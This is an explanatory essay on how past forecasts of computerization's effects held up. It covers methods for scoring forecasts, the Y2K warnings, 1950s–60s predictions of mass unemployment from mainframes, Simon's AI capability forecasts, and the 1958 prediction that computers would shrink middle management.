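# How well past forecasts of computerization's social and economic effects held up

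## What was forecast, and how can such forecasts be scored?

Computerization is the spread of computers and computer-controlled machines through work and daily life. It began in the 1950s, when governments and large companies bought their first mainframes, room-sized central computers that handled payrolls, accounts and census returns. IBM's System/360 mainframe, released in 1964, became the industry standard, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*. General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, but factories didn't adopt robots in large numbers until much later. Word processors and then personal computers changed offices in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s, big firms bought enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which run a company's accounts, orders, stock and staff records in one piece of software, and the World Wide Web brought the internet to the general public.

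People made forecasts during each wave of computerization. Technologists extrapolated from the machines they were building, and economists from earlier rounds of mechanization. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its first numerical projections of employment by occupational group for 1960–70. Expert panels pooled their opinions, as in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study for RAND, an American research institute. It was an early Delphi study, in which anonymous experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. Futurists wrote scenarios, as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener did in *The Year 2000* (1967). Unions and social critics mostly warned of lost jobs and worse work.

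Consultants and vendors also made forecasts, and they had a commercial interest in them. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalls from years of consulting on computer security that hardware makers sponsored papers claiming that the average firm could not survive long without its computers. A firm that believed this would buy a second mainframe as a backup. Then in the early 1990s an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate destroyed the systems of hundreds of London firms, and nobody reported that any of them went out of business.

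### Capability, adoption and effect

A capability forecast is a claim about what machines will be able to do by a given date. An adoption forecast is a claim about how many people or firms will use a technology by then. An effect forecast is a claim about what that use will do to jobs, wages, firms, productivity or society. Forecasters often combine all three in one sentence, so it helps to separate the claims before scoring them.

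Suppose that in 1970 a forecaster predicts that by 1980 a machine will read handwritten order forms, half of all mail-order firms will own one, and these firms will therefore employ half as many order clerks. The machine goes on sale in 1979. By 1980, 55% of the firms have one, and it halves the work in each order. But cheaper handling lets the firms cut their prices, orders more than double, and the number of clerks rises by a tenth. The forecaster was right about the machine's capability and adoption but wrong about its effect on employment, having tacitly assumed that the number of orders would stay the same.

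A single word can determine whether a forecast is about capability or adoption. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked several hundred old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Under the study's rules, a prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a prediction that they would be commonplace by then did not.

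### Scoring a date

Few events happen in exactly the predicted year, so scorers must decide how large an error to allow. Mullins allows 30% of the horizon, the time between making the forecast and the date it refers to. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event must have happened within that range. The hit rate is the share of forecasts that succeed.

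The 30% margin is a judgement call, as Mullins acknowledges. It allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years in either direction and a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine, so equal hit rates at those two horizons would not mean equal precision.

A hit rate also means little without a benchmark. Mullins calculated that a random guess would pass the test about 21% of the time, given horizons of up to 36 years and events that could fall anywhere in a 59-year span. A forecaster with a hit rate of 35% therefore does better than chance, despite being wrong about two times in three.

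Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't measure the size of a miss, so Mullins also records the error in years. If a forecaster named 1990 and the technology emerged in 1987, the signed error is −3 and the absolute error is 3. The average signed error shows whether forecasters tend to name dates too early or too late, but opposite misses cancel out, so one event ten years early and another ten years late average to zero. The average absolute error, which is ten in that case, shows how far off they were. An event that never happened has no error in years, so both averages leave out the worst failures.

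### Scoring a number

Forecasts of effects usually predict quantities, and how accurate they look can depend on how the error is measured. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, gives an example: an occupation has 8,000 workers in the base year, and BLS projects 11,000 for the target year, but the actual figure is 10,000. The projected level is 10% too high, but the projected growth is 50% too high, because BLS expected 3,000 new jobs and only 2,000 appeared.

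The remaining test compares a forecast with a naive one, a simple benchmark that a useful forecast must beat. *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) uses two naive forecasts. One assumes that nothing changes, and the other assumes that the change over the previous period of the same length will repeat. Suppose, to add an invented figure to Rosenthal's, that the occupation had grown from 6,500 to 8,000 workers over the previous period.

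| Forecast | Predicted workers | Error in level | Predicted change (actual: +2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's projection | 11,000 | 10% too high | +3,000 |
| Naive: no change | 8,000 | 20% too low | 0 |
| Naive: past change repeats | 9,500 | 5% too low | +1,500 |

The agency's modelled forecasts are more accurate than assuming no change but less accurate than extending the past trend in a straight line.

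Forecasts look most accurate when they are scored on the level of employment, because most of the workers are already in place when the forecast is made. In another of Rosenthal's examples, an agency projects that employment will grow from 100,000 to 105,000, but it falls to 95,000. The error in level is only 10.5%, hardly more than in the table, yet the agency got the direction wrong. Direction may be what matters to someone choosing a career.

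Forecasts of direction also need a benchmark, and the obvious one is a coin toss. Stekler and Thomas found that BLS correctly forecast the direction of change for 9 of 14 labor force participation rates (the share of an age and sex group that works or looks for work). Coin tosses would get at least 9 right about one time in five, so this result is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

The "actual" figure is also uncertain. Rosenthal notes that with a standard error of 10% in the survey, the true number in the target year could be anywhere from 9,000 to 11,000, so the agency's projection of 11,000 might have been exactly right. A single target year may also fall in a recession, so Stekler and Thomas put more weight on trends and benchmarks than on the difference between one projection and one outcome.

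### Scoring confidence

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches the results. Claims made with 90% confidence should come true about 90% of the time. Testing calibration requires many forecasts with stated probabilities, and those are scarce.

In July 1998, Anderson gave a Cambridge seminar probabilities for how Britain would be affected if computers failed when the year changed to 2000. He put the chance of serious national disruption at perhaps 5%, lesser but significant disruption at 15%, indirect disruption through business failures overseas at 60%, and no measurable economic damage at 20%. The outcome was closest to the last of these.

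The Brier score is a common measure of such forecasts. It adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the result, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. Anderson's score was 1.03, while giving each outcome 25% would have scored 0.75. This was a poor forecast, but it does not show poor calibration, since outcomes given a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Anderson complained that few of the supposed experts would predict the outcome at all, and those who made no forecast cannot be scored.

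### What distorts the record

Vague wording is the most common problem in scoring forecasts. Mullins reports that the RAND panel of 1964 expected armies to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka had been in use since 1942, so the panel either overlooked it or meant something else. Of the 435 forecasts that Mullins could check, 41% needed moderate or heavy interpretation, which leaves the scorer room to be lenient or harsh.

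Memory is also selective, because people remember striking quotations, and predictions of collapse are more quotable than predictions that little will happen. Before 2000, the Australian Treasury held that the greatest immediate threat from the date change was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. Anyone who scored 1990s forecasters from famous headlines would miss that forecast. Scorers can avoid this bias by choosing their sources first and then including every forecast in them. Mullins drew as many forecasts as possible, including dull ones, from each of 16 documents.

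Statistical categories also change before a forecast's target date. BLS made 1980–90 projections for 687 occupations, but by Rosenthal's count evaluators could compare only 132 of them, or 19%, with later figures. The share was 47% for the 1960–75 projections and 70% for 1984–95. The missing occupations are probably not a random sample, because statisticians redraw categories partly in response to changes in work, and computers were changing much of it.

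### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A self-defeating forecast prompts action that prevents the event it predicts. Marking it wrong counts a useful warning as a failure, but excusing it gives any alarmist the same excuse. This problem makes forecasts about the year-2000 problem, or Y2K, especially hard to score.

Programmers had long stored years as two digits, which made sense in the 1960s, when data sat on 80-column punched cards and storage was expensive (Thomas 2017, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*). A program that reads 2000 as "00" places it before 1999, so it sorts records wrongly and miscalculates ages, interest and expiry dates. The programmer Bob Bemer published warnings in 1971 and 1979, to little effect. In 1993 Peter de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000" reached technology managers, and later forecasts were more pessimistic. According to Archives of IT, the research consultancy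 Forrester predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations. In February 1999 a US Senate committee warned in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that the country had no national strategic plan to keep critical infrastructure running.

Then the date passed with only minor faults. Anyone who claims that a warning prevented the harm it predicted has to name the action that averted it. Here that is easy, because American government and business had spent about $100 billion on repairs. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee judged the money well spent. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body under United Nations auspices, concluded that the full extent of the threat "will never be known" because the repairs had worked.

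The Y2K warning can still be checked against evidence. It was a conditional claim that systems would fail if nobody repaired them, and some evidence about unrepaired systems comes from tests. Chrysler turned the clocks at one assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found 83 that used dates. About three of those had faults, but Kraft would have had to halt production wherever one failed. Thomas, who led Y2K work at a large consultancy, cites both cases as signs that the danger was real.

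Tests also contradicted one of the most alarming forecasts. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices, to fail. According to the Senate committee, test results by the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Repairs can hardly account for a difference that large, so the original estimate was wrong.

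The sceptics' main evidence is that places that did little to prepare for Y2K had no serious failures. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) points to Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and to Eastern Europe and millions of small firms. Quiggin argues that most organizations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. The Cooperation Center's spending index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems in a country, ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, with no clear difference in results.

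These places are not a clean comparison group, however. Software makers sent their patches all over the world, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* stresses, so a firm could benefit without doing any work itself. Late starters also had better tools, and the cost of repairing a line of mainframe code fell from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents. Quiggin replies that free-riding on this scale does not fit the official story, in which somebody had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He adds that the forecasts could have been tested before 2000, because the consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, and no critical system was reported to have failed that year.

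Anderson's survey of Cambridge University comes closest to showing directly what would have happened if nobody had acted, because he assessed this for each fault. The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, including hospital staff, laboratories and kitchens. By December 1999 Anderson had found no bug that would have seriously harmed its operations if ignored until January. But he had also worked at a bank whose accounting package would have begun to fail 180 days before the millennium, starting with 180-day deposits, and the bank spent a fortune fixing it.

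The fairest score is therefore mixed. Warnings about large financial systems that relied on dates were probably sound, and they prompted repairs that prevented the predicted failures, but those about embedded chips and small businesses were mostly false alarms. The people involved still disagree. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin found that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

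## Did mainframe computers bring the mass unemployment that was predicted?

Mainframe computers did not bring mass unemployment. Between 1950 and 1970, as mainframes spread through American government and business, the number of employed Americans rose by a third, and the unemployment rate was slightly lower at the end of the period than at the start. But some of the best-informed observers of the new machines had forecast mass unemployment, and parts of what they expected did come true.

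### The warnings

In 1949 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote to the head of the car workers' union that computer control would lead to "the factory without employees" (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years.

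The next year Wiener published the forecast in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which the linguist Mark Liberman quotes in Language Log's *AI panics*. Barring war or political upheaval, Wiener expected the new tools to take ten to twenty years to become established. He predicted they would cause unemployment beside which "the depression of the thirties will seem a pleasant joke". Taken literally, this meant unemployment above 25% some time around 1960 to 1970, since about a quarter of American workers had been jobless in 1933. Wiener added that the dates were largely an economic matter, on which he was no expert.

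*Cybernation* (Michael, 1962) gave a much more detailed version. Donald Michael, a social scientist, used the word "cybernation" for automation and computers together. He predicted that within about twenty years machines would take over most of the routine blue-collar and white-collar tasks that they could do, and would also do "a credible job of original thinking", as good as that of most middle-level staff. He wrote that the government would probably have to support part of the population through public works indefinitely. Unusually for a forecaster, Michael listed his assumptions, including that arms spending would stay high and that social attitudes would change little.

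Michael's evidence came from particular workplaces. The US Census Bureau needed 50 statisticians in 1960 for tabulations that had taken 4,100 in 1950. Car industry employment had fallen from 746,000 in 1955 to 614,000, and automatic lifts had displaced 40,000 operators in New York. He thought that firms would mostly stop hiring rather than fire people, so the damage would become obvious only when the equipment was already running. A reviewer in Dissent's *Cybernation* concluded that the real question would very soon be whether industrial workers had any hours of work at all.

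In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution published a memorandum on computers, weapons and human rights. The committee claimed, in passages reprinted in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*, that computers and self-regulating machines had created a system of almost unlimited capacity that needed "progressively less human labor". Life magazine reported that the group thought a US job crisis was imminent and the system of work and wages "no longer viable". These passages give no year or unemployment rate, so they are harder to score than Wiener's forecast or Michael's.

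RAND's Delphi study of the same year did produce a date. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, sent four rounds of questionnaires to six panels of experts and got about 15 replies per panel in each round. The automation panel's median date for the automation of office work and services, leading to "displacement of 25% of current work force", was 1975. Almost all its members thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while most trusted counter-measures to prevent it. They had the most faith in creating new types of employment and the least in laws to protect household and service jobs from automation. Gordon and Helmer also warned that an automated economy might need only "the very ablest people" to manage it.

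### The case from demand

Official forecasters were calmer. Davenport's *Decades of Fearing Automation but Hoping for Augmentation* quotes a 1954 newspaper report in which the US Labor Department predicted that clerical employment would keep growing despite the new office machines. In 1966, the fullest reply to the pessimists came from a commission that Congress had set up two years earlier because unemployment had stayed high for a decade. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther, to whom Wiener had written, and the head of IBM.

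In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress argued that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Its reasoning was mostly arithmetic. If each hour of work yields 3% more than last year and the economy produces no more than before, employers need about 3% fewer hours. If the labor force is also growing, the newcomers need jobs too. Unemployment therefore stays level only when

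growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labor force − the yearly fall in working hours.

The Commission used this calculation to explain why unemployment rose between 1953 and 1960. Output grew by only 2.4% a year in that period, and another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the increase. From the end of 1960 output grew by more than 4.5% a year, helped by tax cuts, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. Computers remained in use during those five years, so they can hardly have been the main cause of the earlier unemployment.

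The Commission also checked the productivity figures for signs of a technological revolution. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year since 1947. Excluding farming, the rise was smaller, from 2% to 2.5%. This was an acceleration but not the "glut of productivity" some people feared, and the Commission expected no sharp break in the next decade.

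The Commission still saw a risk of rising unemployment. It expected economy-wide output per hour to grow by about 2.8% a year and the labor force by 1.9%, with hours falling slowly. Output would then have to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising, and the US economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% a year for long. The Commission therefore recommended public jobs for the hardest-to-place workers and a guaranteed minimum income for families. Reuther and four other members still complained that its report lacked urgency.

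### What happened to employment

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey gives these annual averages for the years in which forecasters wrote or their forecasts fell due.

| Year | Unemployment rate | People in work | Forecast made or due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5.3% | 58.9 million | Wiener's book |
| 1960 | 5.5% | 65.8 million | Start of Wiener's range |
| 1964 | 5.2% | 69.3 million | Triple Revolution memorandum and RAND study |
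| 1970 | 4.9% | 78.7 million | End of Wiener's range |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 85.8 million | RAND panel's date for 25% displacement |
| 1982 | 9.7% | 99.5 million | End of the twenty years in *Cybernation* |

Wiener's forecast was wrong. Unemployment did not reach 7% in any year his forecast covered, and it averaged 3.5% in 1969. Michael had quoted an estimate that the country would need 13.5 million more jobs in the 1960s just to keep up with the growing labor force. Employment rose by 12.9 million between 1960 and 1970, and the unemployment rate fell.

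Unemployment in 1975 and 1982 was closer to what the pessimists had predicted, but the economy was in recession in both years. The first recession followed a jump in oil prices, and the second came after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates very high to stop inflation. By 1989 unemployment was back to 5.3%, although computers had spread much further. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have surged. Between 1965 and 1975 output grew by about 3% a year and employment by 1.9%, so output per worker rose by little more than 1% a year, more slowly than before.

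The Commission's forecasts held up better. Unemployment fell while the economy grew quickly and rose when growth dropped below the 4% the Commission had called for. Its productivity forecast was too high, if anything, and the labor force grew faster than the Commission expected.

The RAND panel's forecast of 25% displacement is harder to score. "Current work force" could mean office workers or everybody, and displaced workers may find other jobs. According to the Commission, 14.1 million Americans were out of work at some point in 1964 and at least 8 million changed jobs, when average employment was about 70 million. A 25% displacement spread over eleven years could be hard to detect amid that much turnover. If the panel meant lasting unemployment, the forecast was clearly wrong, since employment grew by 24% between 1964 and 1975.

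Some groups of workers did lose jobs, although national averages don't show it. Coal mining employment fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and in the mid-1960s there were 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. Michael had warned that Black workers would suffer most, because their steadiest work had been on docks and in factories and mines. In 1964 unemployment was 4.6% for white workers and 9.8% for others. Discrimination and poor schooling contributed to that gap, as Michael noted, but he predicted which workers would be hurt much more accurately than how many.

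### What computers could do, and when

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, made some of the period's boldest forecasts of what computers would be able to do, but he was optimistic about jobs. His record shows that someone could expect great advances in computing without expecting mass unemployment.

In a 1957 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell and published in 1958, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. The economist Timothy Taylor reprints them on the blog Conversable Economist.

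- A computer would be the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years late.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. In the 1990s David Cope's software wrote imitations of Bach that some listeners took for the real thing, but critics still disagree about the value of such music.
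- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Computer models became influential, but most psychological theories are still verbal.

None of the four came true by 1967, or within the 30% margin that Mullins allows, which would extend the deadline to 1970.

Simon went further in 1960, predicting that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". By 1980 they were nowhere near this. Even in 2026, when AI does a good deal of office work and programming, no machine can do the whole job of a plumber or a nurse.

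The RAND panel's capability forecasts were more mixed. Gordon and Helmer charted the items in order of median date, so each range in the table comes from the dated items on either side.

| Item | Panel's median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link from stores to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–75 | Electronic card authorization began in 1973; direct debits in shops spread in the 1980s |
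| Automated search of legal information | 1975–79 | The Lexis service opened in 1973 |
| Automated rapid transit | 1975–79 | London's Victoria line opened with automatic trains in 1968, San Francisco's BART in 1972 |
| Libraries that find and copy documents automatically | 1975–79 | Large full-text archives went online in the 1990s |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1975–79 | Fluent translation of everyday text arrived in the late 2010s |
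| Machine that understands IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | No machine could answer such varied printed questions until the 2020s |
| Universal language arising from automated communication | 1990–2000 | Has not happened |
| Newspapers transmitted to the home and printed there | 1990–2010 | Never common; readers went to websites instead, from the mid-1990s |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Implants have let paralysed patients control computers since 2004, but none extends intelligence |

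The panel was good at forecasting systems that store records, send them or follow fixed rules, some of which arrived earlier than it predicted. Its forecasts for language and general reasoning were off by decades. The translation forecast proved wrong almost at once. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) cites a US advisory committee's 1966 finding that no machine could translate general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one.

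### Simon's economic argument

Muehlhauser points out that Simon's "any work" sentence comes from an explanation of why people would still have work to do, though people often quote it as a prediction that jobs would disappear. Simon relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else could do it better.

Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or give 10 haircuts in an hour, while a person can process 5 invoices or give 2 haircuts. The machine is better at both. But each haircut it gives means 10 fewer invoices processed, while each haircut the person gives means only 2.5 fewer. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the haircuts to people.

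Simon predicted that in 1980 people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve handling rough, unpredictable surroundings, operating machinery such as earth-movers, solving unfamiliar problems and dealing with others face to face. This held up well, as such jobs were still plentiful in 1980 and many are still hard to automate. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, but his economic forecast didn't depend on that. If machines could do everything, people would specialize where their disadvantage was smallest, and if machines could do only some things, people would do the rest.

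Comparative advantage predicts which work people will do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay well, especially if machines become cheap enough to use for haircuts too. It also doesn't guarantee enough spending to employ everybody, so the Commission's argument about demand was needed as well.

### Where the pessimists' argument broke

To predict that computers would cause mass unemployment, the pessimists had to assume that machines would soon be able to do most routine work, that employers would adopt them quickly, and that output would not grow enough for displaced workers to find new jobs.

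The forecasters were too optimistic about what the machines could do. In *AI panics*, Liberman says that Wiener seriously underestimated how hard it would be for machines to recognize patterns and control complex mechanisms. One of Liberman's readers replied that Wiener was not far off about car factories, since General Motors installed a robot in 1961 and Fiat was advertising a car "built by robots" by the end of the 1970s. That is fair, but using a few robots on an assembly line takes much less automation than running a factory without employees.

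Adoption was also slow. The Commission cited the economist Edwin Mansfield's study of 12 important innovations in four industries. The innovations took about 14 years on average to go from invention to first commercial use, and then another 1 to 15 years to reach half the firms in the industry. An invention of 1950 might therefore reach half the firms in its industry between 1965 and 1979.

These two errors explain why the effects came late, but not why mass unemployment failed to appear where machines did take over the work. The decisive mistake was underestimating how much output would grow. According to the Commission's figures, average output per hour in the private economy rose by 81% between 1947 and 1965. If output had stayed the same, employers would have needed 45% fewer hours of work. But output grew even faster than productivity, and total employment rose by 22%.

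One of Michael's own examples shows the same thing. The Bell telephone system handled 50% more calls than ten years earlier with only 10% more staff. He took this as a sign of jobs that would never be created. But Americans were making so many more calls that Bell needed more employees even though each one handled 36% more calls.

Farming shows what happens when demand does not keep up with productivity. Output per hour on farms rose by 5.7% a year after the war, but farm output rose by only 1.4% a year because people can eat only so much. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The pessimists were right that machines can destroy jobs in an industry with limited demand, but they wrongly applied this to the whole economy, where people who spend less on food can spend more on something else.

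Michael granted that there might be enough useful tasks to occupy everyone, but he thought this would require continuous central planning of public projects. Instead, people stayed employed mainly because of tax cuts and ordinary consumer spending.

### Early, or wrong?

Wiener's defenders often say that he was early, not wrong. A writer in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) conceded that many people still considered his 1950 forecast overblown but argued that the trend was beginning to support it. In 2015, after 65 years of computerization, US unemployment averaged 5.3%, the same as in 1950, and about 149 million people were in work.

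Some forecasts of what computers would be able to do can reasonably be called early. Simon and Newell predicted the right event in chess but got the date wrong by thirty years. The employment forecasts were not merely early, because many of the expected tools did arrive and the predicted unemployment did not follow. Michael expected computers to recognize fingerprints within two decades and so eliminate jobs that depended on checking identity, such as the bank teller's. The FBI was searching fingerprints by computer by about 1980, yet American banks employed far more tellers in 1982 than in 1962. A future machine might still cause mass unemployment, but that would not make a forecast about the machines of the 1960s correct.

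Another defence of Wiener's warning is that it was conditional. According to the online essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, he expected a depression only if nobody took counter-measures. As with Y2K, this defence depends on identifying a specific action that averted the harm, and the best candidate is the government's effort to raise demand in the early 1960s. But the late 1950s give a rough idea of what happened without such an effort. The Commission blamed "passive public policy" for unemployment in those years, yet the rate peaked at 6.8% in 1958, about a quarter of its level in 1933.

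In 1964, Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* that unemployment caused by automation was no longer a matter of conjecture. The unemployment rate that year was 5.2%, and it fell by a third over the next five years.

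## Did computers shrink middle management and centralize decisions?

In "Management in the 1980's", a 1958 Harvard Business Review article, business professors Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that computers would shrink middle management and return power to headquarters. The article also helped to popularize the term "information technology". Many large firms did cut their middle managers at about the time the article predicted. But the number of managers in the whole economy kept rising, and computers centralized some decisions and decentralized others.

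### What Leavitt and Whisler predicted

Middle managers work between the executives who set policy and the supervisors who oversee daily operations. In 1958 large American companies were hiring them in great numbers and giving them more decisions to make. Leavitt and Whisler expected both trends to reverse by the 1980s. They made four claims:

- Companies would need fewer middle managers.
- Most of the remaining middle-management jobs would become more routine, while a few would move up into top management.
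- Large companies would take decisions back to headquarters.
- The top group would grow and do more of the planning and other creative work.

The argument assumed that middle managers mostly carried information between the top of the company and its operations, according to the summary in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993). If a computer could do that, executives could bypass them. Better-informed executives could also make decisions that they had previously left to others. Mathematical methods would turn some judgements, such as how much stock to hold, into rules that a junior manager or a machine could apply. The company would end up shaped like an hourglass, with few managers in the middle.

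The forecast gave a decade but no quantities, so any clear fall in the number of middle managers by the end of the 1980s would make the first claim true. The other three are harder to check because no official statistics record how routine or creative a manager's job is.

### Drucker's verdict

By the early 1970s the forecast looked badly wrong. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker recalled that experts had expected middle management to disappear by 1980. "Very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely", he wrote. Middle management began to boom just as the predictions were circulating, and the boom lasted twenty years.

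Drucker was right about the direction, but he was judging a stronger claim than Leavitt and Whisler had made. They had forecast that middle management would decline, not disappear, and their deadline was still a decade away. Leavitt had already made this defence in the mid-1960s, when he and Klahr noted in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* that 1986 was still twenty years off. They conceded that computers had not eliminated middle managers and had hardly affected top managers' jobs. Information was moving to the center, but decision-making was not clearly moving with it.

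Klahr and Leavitt also explained the delay. A program can replace payroll clerks and much of their supervision because a company can specify every step of preparing a payroll, but nobody can specify in advance how to decide whether to build a new factory. They expected programs that make good but fallible guesses to start reaching such decisions within a few years. Like Simon's capability forecasts, their forecast was far too early.

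The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey gives a rough check on all these claims, because it doesn't separate middle managers from other managers. Its categories also changed in 1983, so figures from before and after that year aren't comparable.

| Year | Managers in work | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 7.1 million | 10.7% |
| 1970 | 8.3 million | 10.5% |
| 1980 | about 11 million | 11.2% |
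| 1983 (new categories) | 10.8 million | 10.7% |
| 1995 | 17.2 million | 13.8% |
| 2000 | 19.8 million | 14.6% |

The number of managers rose in the 1960s, but no faster than total employment, so there was no boom of the kind Drucker described. This is partly because of how managers were defined. Until 1983 the category included shopkeepers and other business owners, whose numbers were falling, and left out most of the engineers, accountants and market researchers whom Drucker counted as part of the new middle. Professional and technical employment grew by about half in the 1960s.

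### The layoffs of the 1980s and 1990s

Then large companies began to cut jobs. Nearly all Fortune 1000 firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, according to *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997). Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite a 1988 magazine estimate that information technology had eliminated almost a third of America's middle-management jobs, or about two million. Another estimate from the same period put the loss since 1979 at just over one million jobs, including those of professional staff as well as managers. Some management scholars at the time called Leavitt and Whisler visionary.

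Drucker changed his mind too. In the 1980s, in *Slimming Management's Midriff*, he still reported that middle management in many companies had grown three or four times faster than sales. But in *The Coming of the New Organization* (1988), he predicted that in 20 years the typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management and at most a third as many managers. His reasoning was close to that of the forecast he had dismissed. He now argued that whole layers of managers only relayed information, without making decisions or leading. One large defence contractor had found that perhaps 6 of its 14 layers existed only because nobody had asked what information its top managers needed.

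The national figures don't show a collapse. Between 1983 and 2000, during the downsizing era, the number of managers rose by 84% while total employment rose by 34%. Some of that growth may reflect more generous job titles, and the new category included accountants and buyers. But the growth is still hard to reconcile with a net loss of a third of all middle managers. Counts of layoffs at large firms leave out the managers other employers were hiring. Drucker's own forecast came due in 2008, when the country had more managers than in 1988. That doesn't quite settle whether he was right, because his forecast was about the typical large business. Pinsonneault and Kraemer retold it as a cut of over 60% in the whole American middle-management workforce within a decade, which is a much bolder claim.

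The number of management layers is a better measure of what happened inside large firms. The economists Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf found in 2006 that more than 300 large American companies had become flatter since the mid-1980s, with fewer levels between the chief executive and division heads and more people reporting directly to the chief executive.

The verdict on each of the four claims therefore depends on the date and on the measure.

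| Claim | Early 1970s | Mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer middle managers | Wrong so far | Right for many large firms; total number of managers still rising |
| More routine jobs for the rest | Little support | Little support |
| Decisions return to headquarters | Information did, decisions mostly did not | Mixed |
| Larger, more creative top group | Hardly any change | Larger in many big firms; creativity unmeasured |

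The second claim has the weakest record. Whisler's own study of 19 insurance companies, published in 1970, found that computers made middle managers' work more routine. But a 1964 study of eight companies in different industries found that managers' jobs had become more complex, with more planning and less time spent on control. In a 1987 survey, 75 middle managers from 14 organizations said office automation had made their work more demanding and interesting.

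### Did computers cause the cuts?

Even where middle managers lost their jobs, computers may not have been the reason. One large oil company cut its management by 40% before its president asked for a better information system. The new system did the work of scores of analysts and managers, which helped the company run without them, but it could hardly have prompted the cuts.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer studied a similar case in detail at a Canadian gas distributor they call Energy Inc. The company had a near-monopoly until 1986, when deregulation brought in large competitors and profits fell. Between 1988 and 1991 it cut its middle managers from 173 to 155, while its total staff grew from 1,318 to 1,397. In one section, executives installed a system that gave the head of operations direct access to production data, and two years later they laid off the managers who had handled those data.

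This is the mechanism Leavitt and Whisler described. Yet most of the software the company used to make the cuts was already running before 1986, and executives had not used it to remove anyone. Computers made the cuts possible, and competition gave executives a reason to make them. This evidence comes from only one company, though, which the researchers chose because its decisions were highly centralized and they expected a strong effect there.

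### Why the early research conflicted

Attewell and Rule (1984), in *Computing and Organizations*, reviewed what researchers had learned in the quarter-century since Leavitt and Whisler's forecast. They were puzzled that so many people wrote as if the effects of computers were certain, when the evidence was fragmentary and contradictory. Several case studies supported the forecast. But the sociologist Peter Blau and colleagues had found that computer use was associated with more levels of management and more local decision-making. Other researchers found that computers had no effect on the distribution of power, or reinforced the existing one.

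Attewell and Rule thought these findings conflicted only if computers had to have the same effect everywhere. They thought the effects might well vary with a firm's size, its industry, its workers' skills and how routine the work already was. Case studies of a few organizations couldn't show which of these factors mattered, so they called for comparisons across representative samples. Rule and colleagues later interviewed managers at about 184 computerized private firms and found that computers had made management control closer and more precise. This fits part of the 1958 forecast, but closer control doesn't necessarily mean centralized decisions, because executives who can check results quickly may be more willing to let others decide.

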